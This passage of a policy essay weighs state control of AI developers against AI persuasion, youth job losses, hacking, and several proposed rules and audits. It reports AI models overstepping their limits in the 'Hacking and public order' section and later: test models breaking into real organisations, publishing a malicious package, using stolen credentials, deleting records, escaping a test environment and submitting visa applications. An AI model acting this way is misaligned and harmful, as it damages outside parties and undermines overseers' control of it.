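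A campaign can show an advertisement to millions of people who never asked for it, but it cannot make them talk to a chatbot for six minutes. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most studies of AI persuasion expose participants to it whether or not they would have chosen it. Voters do not seem to be seeking out political conversations with chatbots in large numbers either. Velez and his co-authors cite figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the US midterm elections. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%.

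Even a tiny share of a very large number of conversations can involve many people, and those who ask for advice invite the long, detailed answers that persuade best. But they probably also follow politics closely and are hard to persuade. Campaigns have reportedly begun using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, which would reach people who did not seek out the persuasion. None of these studies measured whether this or any other use of AI changed an election result.

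There is good evidence that AI could affect an election, but little evidence that it has. Persuasion is a normal part of democracy, so a chatbot that persuades voters makes an election less fair only if something else is wrong, such as a hidden instruction from its owner or a flood of false claims that opponents never see and can't answer.

### Jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed American figures on AI and employment, drawn from the payroll company ADP's records of between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. It found no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

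Young workers did worse. Between 2022 and mid-2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, which is the study's headline figure. The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer beginners, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the work.

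The economists call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Part of it disappears when they account for differences in education between occupations. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so more expensive borrowing is a poor explanation for it.

*Generative AI*, a French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, similarly reports that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

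Canadian data give less reason to blame AI for the decline in youth hiring. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as one would expect if a weak labour market were hurting beginners in all kinds of work.

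Job losses from AI should be easier to find in call centres, since chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts global employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, the only such declines since 2009. But The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) describes continued growth in the Philippines, where outsourcing employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. Even in an industry this exposed to AI, the decline has been slow and has not reached every country.

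*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), published by the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and few firms have adopted AI deeply. This conclusion still seems right. The paper also cites a survey in which 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk. That fear could affect politics well before job losses do.

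### From lost jobs to unstable politics

Older research on trade and robots gives some idea of how job losses affect politics. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi, 2020) found that among American areas facing heavy competition from Chinese imports, mostly white areas became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while areas where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that western Europeans whose jobs were more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right.

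Larger economic shocks have had larger political effects, though the kind of shock matters. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Funke, Schularick and Trebesch examined elections in 20 advanced economies from 1870 to 2014. They found that far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30% on average after a financial crisis, but found no similar pattern after ordinary recessions. Hardship can also make people withdraw from politics. After the factory closed in the Austrian village of Marienthal around 1930, the sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found resignation and declining political activity rather than revolt.

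Not all of this counts as instability. Someone who loses a job and votes for a different party is using an election as intended, even if that party is extreme. The studies of trade and robots did not test whether job losses disrupted voting or led to people losing their rights.

The damage so far is also smaller than in those cases. A shortfall in hiring among workers in their early twenties is serious for them, but less severe than a banking collapse or the closure of a town's only employer. If AI begins to displace experienced workers quickly, the older research gives good reason to expect angrier and more polarized politics, but much less reason to expect elections to fail.

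### Hacking and public order

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the public evidence by combining about fifteen benchmarks. It found the model roughly seven months (plausibly 3 to 13) ahead of the existing trend, mainly at exploiting software flaws.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better than older models at finding flaws. Recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software tool, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos.

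A month after Anthropic launched Mythos, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that early fears looked exaggerated. This is only weakly reassuring because Anthropic had kept the model from most potential attackers. Epoch AI expected that wide availability would force organisations to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

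Accidents have shown more directly what such models can do to outsiders. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and they did.

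In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, an older model mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and it considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also admitted that its pre-release testing had given no warning of misconduct this severe. Most of what the public knows about the incidents comes from the company responsible,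 although it has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and staff.

These break-ins did not disrupt a vote, a court or a police force, but an attacker with the same abilities could tamper with voter rolls or cut the power on polling day. A government does not have to wait for that before acting, but it would have to justify acting by the risk rather than by past harm to democratic stability. The size of that risk depends on how well election offices and power companies protect themselves.

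### Whether control of a few developers would help

A government that controls OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can reduce a harm only to the extent that the harm depends on those companies. Open-weight models therefore make it hard to answer the second question of the proportionality test, whether a measure serves its aim. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) gives the example of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model released in late January 2026. An independent evaluation found it competitive on structured security tasks with American models about two months older, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

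Cost is a second limit. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that held for other tasks, work that needs $1 million of computing today would cost about $77,000 after one year and $6,000 after two. More companies could then soon offer capabilities that only a few rich ones can offer at first.

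Whether government control would reduce the risk of AI persuasion depends on who is doing the persuading. If a company might secretly instruct its own popular chatbot to favour a candidate, controlling that company would address the risk directly. The danger comes from the chatbot's large audience, so a rival model with few users would not recreate it. Inspection could also catch covert persuasion, because it has to appear in the chatbot's answers.

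Government control of American developers does much less to stop a campaign or a foreign government that runs its own persuasion bots. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 5 with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model. In a single open conversation about basic income, Claude moved opinion by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek by 0.56. An operator who lost access to Claude would keep about two-thirds of the effect by switching to DeepSeek.

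Government control of AI developers looks least useful for protecting jobs. Any loss of work comes from decisions by thousands of employers, who can switch to an open-weight model if the leading ones become unavailable or expensive. Holding back a new frontier model might delay the next round of automation, but employers could still automate work with existing models. Taxes, training or hiring subsidies would do more to protect entry-level jobs, and none of them requires authority over a model.

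The case for government control is strongest in hacking, where delaying a model's release by even a few months is useful. While only selected organisations had Mythos Preview, they could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Uren thinks that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk. He is probably right that such models will become widely available, but preparation takes time, and a delay can provide some if defenders use it. A government can expect no more than such a delay from an order restricting a Mythos-class model, and the order loses most of its value once a comparable open-weight model appears.

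The test accidents call for another kind of control. They happened during evaluations, and one involved an internal research model, so a veto over public release would not have prevented them, but rules on how companies isolate and monitor their tests might have. The existence of open-weight competitors does not weaken the case for such rules, because the harm came from the developers' own conduct. Handing the testing to the state would not have been enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

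## What AI companies and officials say for and against state control

Much of what the public knows about dangerous AI models comes from the people who sell them, some of whom also say that the state should take control or warn that it will. They have seen unreleased models, but they also want to win contracts and sell shares, and the officials who respond to them want to win elections. Knowing these interests helps readers identify statements that go against them, though having an interest does not make a speaker's argument wrong.

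### Elected governments and unelected companies

Around the beginning of March 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better" if building artificial general intelligence were a government project. But he added "I obviously don't know" and said such a project did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", as Wilkins reports in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

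Sam Altman's reason was democratic. In a question-and-answer session on X, described in Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), he placed a democratically elected government above "unelected private companies" and said he was terrified of AI companies acting as if they were more powerful than the government. This is close to the strong reading of the accountability premise, but it is no reason to think officials would build such a system well.

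Altman also risked little by making the remark. OpenAI was renegotiating its terms with the Pentagon that week, so deference pleased a customer, and he was praising a project he did not expect to happen. The journalist Casey Newton thought that Altman did not want nationalization, "at least not right now", and hoped a deal with the Pentagon would take pressure off the whole industry. According to PC Gamer, Altman had earlier proposed something much smaller, a national reserve of computing power built for the government's own benefit, and said that governments should not pick winners or bail out losers.

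By September he was stressing a different danger, that one person or company could use an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose their worldview on everyone else. He wrote that the results could be "extremely dystopian" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). That worry counts against his remark in March, because a single government project would also put the most powerful AI under one owner.

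### The warning of a backlash

Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. At an investors' summit in early March 2026, he warned technology companies that they would be nationalized if they were to take away everyone's white-collar job and also "screw the military". *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him describing the "danger for our industry" that left and right will agree only that the state should take over the technology companies. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would be a target, replied "Good point".

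In June, Karp told CNBC that within two years people would find Senator Sanders's demand for half of the AI companies' stock too modest. According to The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*, he also claimed to have spent six months privately warning AI executives.

Palantir had a lot to lose from the dispute that prompted Karp's first warning. Its software runs on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so if the government barred Anthropic from military work, Palantir would have to rebuild its product in the middle of its contracts. Karp's advice to cooperate with the military therefore suited his business, whether or not his forecast was right.

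The forecast is plausible, but it does not justify a takeover. Seizing a developer for refusing a military contract would not restore office workers' jobs, and voters' anger is not enough by itself to meet the proportionality test.

### Nuclear weapons and aircraft

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI will reset geopolitics "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". For foreign policy, he concludes that democracies should share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. For regulation at home, he prefers to compare AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which kill people if companies make them badly. He allows that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material, perhaps relatively soon, and that stronger measures might then be necessary,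 but he does not want governments to get ahead of themselves.

Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would test every model above some threshold of compute for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the tests showed an unacceptable danger, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei wants the law to limit this power to those four risks and to guard against political favouritism.

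That would transfer real authority over model releases to the government, and the company proposing it would be subject to it. But it would do little directly for democratic stability. None of the four risks is persuasion, so the government could not block a chatbot for secretly steering voters. Amodei has a good reason to keep the list narrow, since a broader one might let a president block models for their political effects.

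He does not think either side should have full control. He writes that AI will soon be so capable that he worries it "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". In a television interview in September, he called it "very strange" that a private company was building this technology and said that the government and the public needed "a stake" (quoted in Rupar, 2026). He added that this was why Anthropic had supported regulation, so by "a stake" he seems to have meant a say in decisions, not shares. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, also reports that he prefers joint governance to control by the government alone.

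Critics suspect a commercial motive. When the June essay came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Testing does cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, but a threshold set by compute would exempt most small companies. On 12 September, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him arguing that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. His request fits badly with a commercial motive, since few companies about to sell shares ask for slower growth, although a slowdown that binds every developer also protects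 whoever is ahead.

The Cairo Review draws a stronger conclusion from Anthropic's conduct than Amodei does. It argues that by withholding Mythos from general release, Anthropic conceded the central premise behind state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. Anthropic did concede that somebody must restrict such a model, and developers can hardly maintain after Mythos that release is purely their own business. But the concession doesn't settle whether the developer, a regulator or the army should impose the restriction.

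### Warnings against government AI

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, argued in June 2026 that nationalization would speed up a fusion of companies and government that was already under way. He warned of a "Central Government AI" with more sweeping power over information and behaviour. He wrote that fellow conservatives were right to be afraid, but that the next Democratic administration would inherit whatever powers they created.

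Sacks's advice to imagine an opponent using any new power over AI holds for any party, even though his appeal was partisan and investors like him would lose from a takeover. The advice is awkward for the administration he served, which had by then taken stakes in about a dozen companies and was discussing shares in AI developers too.

Adam Thierer, in an essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds the problem of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. He draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, who argued that a commission responsible for an industry's performance needs the existing companies to stay healthy, so it gradually comes to treat their interests as the public's. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares, and concluded that the only cure was to abolish the board.

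The airline example supports a narrower conclusion than Thierer draws. Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978 but kept the FAA's power to ground unsafe aircraft, and Amodei wants to copy that safety power. Safety regulators can be captured too. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator that relied on developers' staff for its tests would run the same risk.

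Thierer also fears for free speech. He points to Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the war with Iran. The warning is serious, and it concerns licensing more than ownership, since the government does not own those stations. It is a reason to keep any AI regulator away from models' political output. Thierer accepts general regulation and broad taxes as alternatives to public ownership.

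Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, questions whether there is an emergency. At a San Francisco conference on 15 September, where Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown, Huang's advice was "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and comparing AI with nuclear weapons is especially bad for its business because Amodei uses that comparison to argue for tighter limits on chip exports. Huang's appeal to company responsibility is less convincing because developers broke into strangers' computers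 during their own safety tests that summer.

### Vance and the Frankenstein argument

Vice President JD Vance has been the administration's main sceptic about the companies' requests for regulation. On 14 September he said it felt "a little bit weird" that so many of them were begging for rules, and called this "a bit of a Trojan horse", but did not say what hidden aim he suspected. In the same conversation, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026), he said that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China, and that Congress and the White House should agree on any rules so that they would last.

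Vance put the point more sharply on the *All-In* podcast, telling developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," or else build the defences against it. He also said that everybody he knew considered Amodei earnest and that Amodei's appeal was "not about regulatory capture", which largely undercuts the charge that it was a Trojan horse. In the same interview, reported in Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026), Vance complained more specifically that companies desperate to protect themselves from the hacking ability of Anthropic's new models could not get access to the tools they needed.

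Developers reasonably respond to calls to stop by pointing out that a company that stops alone loses its customers and researchers to rivals that carry on, so the danger arrives anyway. Altman, Musk, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's call within days. No company can hold the others to a promise, but governments can, at least within their borders. Vance's complaint about access is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic had chosen which companies could defend themselves with its best model, and those it left out had nobody to appeal to.

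Vance may also have been thinking of his political future. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, sees his half-sceptical manner as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump. It lets him share voters' distrust of AI companies without committing to a law. Robles reported that at the end of September Vance praised cooperation with the industry over regulation. By then he had settled on the option that required the least of the companies.

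### Whether a government could do the work

Even people who want elected officials in charge may doubt that officials can handle frontier AI. Amodei partly agrees, writing that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions and that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until they are hard to manage. This objection is weaker against a power to block dangerous models, which requires a team that can test them, than against a power to run the laboratory, which requires everyone who works there.

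Pay is an obvious obstacle to keeping researchers after a government takeover. The ordinary federal scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, while in 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Congress could lift the limit, but higher pay would not be enough if staff objected to working for the government. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within a week. The Cairo Review makes a similar point about China, where a nationalized laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. No government has yet seized a frontier developer, so an exodus of staff is only a prediction, though the OpenAI revolt makes it believable.

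Defenders of public research can cite the US national laboratories. The Department of Energy owns 17 of them, and contractors run all but one, so most of the scientists are not civil servants and the federal pay scale does not apply to them. This arrangement has kept nuclear physicists at Los Alamos for eight decades. It addresses the legal limits on pay better than it addresses competition for staff, because AI researchers have many more potential employers than warhead designers do.

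Buying equipment may be even harder. In 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for a single large cloud-computing contract called JEDI. It chose Microsoft in 2019, fought Amazon in court, cancelled the contract in 2021 and awarded replacement contracts at the end of 2022. Over a similar period the leading developers went from GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph, to ChatGPT. Public laboratories can build the most advanced computers, but slowly. Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer set its speed record in 2022, three years after the contract was announced, whereas xAI says it built its first Memphis data centre in 122 days. The comparison is a little unfair, since Frontier needed chips that did not exist when the laboratory ordered it.

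Officials do have faster ways to get AI models. In 2025 the Pentagon used flexible agreements worth up to $200 million each to get models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But these agreements worked because private companies already had models to sell, and a government that took over its suppliers would have to produce the next model itself.

A shortage of technical staff affects even modest forms of control. The US government abolished 18F, an in-house software team, in March 2025. When officials restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, they seem to have acted on a warning from Amazon's cloud business, and The Cairo Review describes companies, intelligence agencies and the White House improvising the decision together. Britain has done better, with an AI Security Institute that has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and tests leading models before release.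 The institute is good evidence that a government can learn to inspect AI, but it provides almost no evidence that a government could build a frontier model.

Thierer argues that innovation needs competitors who make different bets, because nobody knows in advance which idea will work. The history of chatbots supports him. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all chatbots, in 2017, but OpenAI, then a much smaller organisation, turned it into ChatGPT. A merged national laboratory might have left the idea with managers who saw less potential in it. Pooling computing power would gain such a laboratory about a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. It would gain that year only once, but it could lose rival ideas for as long as it existed.

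A state can deliberately maintain competition, however. The Manhattan Project paid for several methods of enriching uranium at once. When its first design for a plutonium bomb failed in 1944, Los Alamos already had people working on another. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to compete with the first. Governments have also funded ideas that the market ignored. The internet grew out of a Pentagon network, and a Canadian institute funded largely with public money supported Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks from 2004, when few companies were interested. This record is a strong argument for public research grants and perhaps for a public laboratory alongside the private ones, but it is less relevant to taking over a business with hundreds of millions of users.

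Someone who agrees with Amodei that AI is moving too fast might welcome a state-run laboratory that releases models less often, provided it is also more careful and foreign competitors do not overtake it. Private companies have not always been careful. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The competence objection is therefore strongest against a state that wants to lead the AI race, and fairly weak against one that only wants to be able to stop a dangerous launch.

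### Where the speakers contradict themselves

Altman promised to defer to elected government, but in the same session he pledged that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, because that would violate the Constitution. Courts normally decide what the Constitution allows, so in effect he kept for himself the kind of veto that had brought Anthropic into conflict with the Pentagon. He also called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". Fortune (2026) reported that Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, called a set of broader policy proposals that OpenAI published in April 2026 public relations to cover for "regulatory nihilism". He objected that such large changes to society would not happen unless somebody did the political work.

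Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms but has asked for a regulator, which is consistent if he objects to unlimited power rather than to government power as such. His business plan is harder to reconcile with his warnings. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning to investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The usual defence is that a careful company should stay at the front because others would be worse, but any developer can make that argument about itself.

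President Trump has gone furthest both for and against state control. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and he boasted of having stopped Amodei from doing bad "or potentially bad" things. Later that month he promised never to "stifle" AI and signed the accord under which the companies police themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he called the accord "morally binding", though the text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Yet *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June his administration had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Before that, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic an ultimatum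 over military use.

Officials could reply that there is no contradiction, because permanent rules burden every company all the time, while an emergency order affects one company for a few weeks. That is a fair point about the burden on companies. But rules let a developer comply before a launch, which it cannot do when an order depends on a president's opinion of its chief executive. Being subject to that kind of power is domination in Pettit's sense, and a European court would first ask which law allowed it. Vance's own standard, rules that Congress and the White House agree on, would provide that legal basis, but in June no such rules existed for withdrawing a model.

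## Rules, audits and public models that leave companies in charge

Before a government takes control of an AI developer, it has to show that no milder measure would work as well. Whether it can depends on the harm it wants to prevent. An outside audit might catch a laboratory that tests dangerous models carelessly but miss a chatbot that subtly favours one candidate. Existing measures range from unenforceable promises to laws with large fines, and some proposals would go further while leaving the companies in private hands.

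### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories promised to set up. The first is a set of internal controls. During training and use, these monitor a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and they should also keep the model out of computer systems it was never meant to reach. The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls work, and the third is an outside auditor who checks them again. The fourth is a committee of independent directors that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

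The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and publish a timetable for the technical controls by the end of the year. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

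Banks arrange their internal checks in much the same way, but a public supervisor also inspects the banks and can close them. The accord provides no such supervisor and no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might sue a developer that lied about its audits, but probably not one that openly abandoned the accord. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord and called it only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", as Basu reported.

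The accord is best suited to preventing accidents like the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened because developers had not properly isolated their tests. A competent auditor could have found an internet connection that should not have been there. In October the federal task force also told laboratories to report such incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It did so after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). But none of the accord's four layers covers political persuasion, so a company could pass every audit while its chatbot promoted a candidate to users.

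### Agreed limits on capability

OpenAI has proposed a different voluntary measure. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and cross each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. A shared rule would keep cautious companies from falling behind, a problem OpenAI faced in September when it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment.

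OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. At each step in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely options. Lower scores mean better predictions, so a limit would set the lowest score a model may have.

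Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later by publishing the company's scores and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also warned that loss describes a model only as it is at the end of the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers teach the model to write code or solve scientific problems by rewarding good answers. A developer at the limit could keep improving its models by spending more on that stage.

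Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much this matters by comparing open-weight models that had the same perplexity but came out at different times. Their scores on an index of many benchmarks rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the best models were gaining 10 points a year, models at a fixed perplexity would still gain about 5. A cap would therefore slow progress by half at most, and probably by less, since developers would put more effort into whatever the cap left out. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

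Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also violate antitrust law, so even this voluntary scheme might need the government's permission. If the scheme worked, it would reduce the risk of AI escaping human control, and it might stop one company from getting far enough ahead to threaten the state. It would do nothing about AI persuasion, because existing models can already out-argue champion debaters.

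### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have gone further and passed laws that apply mainly to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state, and the California and Illinois laws protect employees who raise concerns.

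| Law | In force from | Training compute that brings a model under it | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | From January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | More than 10²⁵ operations | No, but the European Commission can test models |

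California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. Each state's attorney general can seek fines. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, while in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered.

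SB 53 is based on trusting companies to design their own precautions, making them disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study by a group at the Carnegie Endowment and other institutes, defends this approach as a way to learn about the risks before legislators commit to detailed rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

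So far, state laws rely more on trusting developers than on checking what they do. The law firm Akerman observes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to check whether a developer is following its own framework. Illinois tries to fix this by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in any state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). But the audits do not begin until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can also do little if that framework is weak.

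The compute threshold is a more immediate problem. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He argued that the threshold alone misses capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower since June. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

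His disclosure does not show that Anthropic's most powerful models fall outside the law. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that "most" means Mythos and Fable could have used more. Still, critics of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had predicted this weakness, warning that a fixed threshold would miss smaller models made dangerous by more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Legislators could fix this without taking control of a company, either by lowering the threshold or by adding tests of what a model can do.

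The laws' definitions of harm limit them more. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. A model that helped attack the power grid could meet that definition, but a chatbot that secretly favoured a candidate would injure nobody, and an attack on a county's voter rolls might ruin an election while causing only a few million dollars in damage. Reportable incidents are also defined narrowly. Unless a model deceives its own developer, an incident must mostly involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. A developer might not have to report that its model broke into a company and copied its customer data.

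These laws may also be short-lived, because Congress could override all three with a weaker one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks but also notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### The EU AI Act

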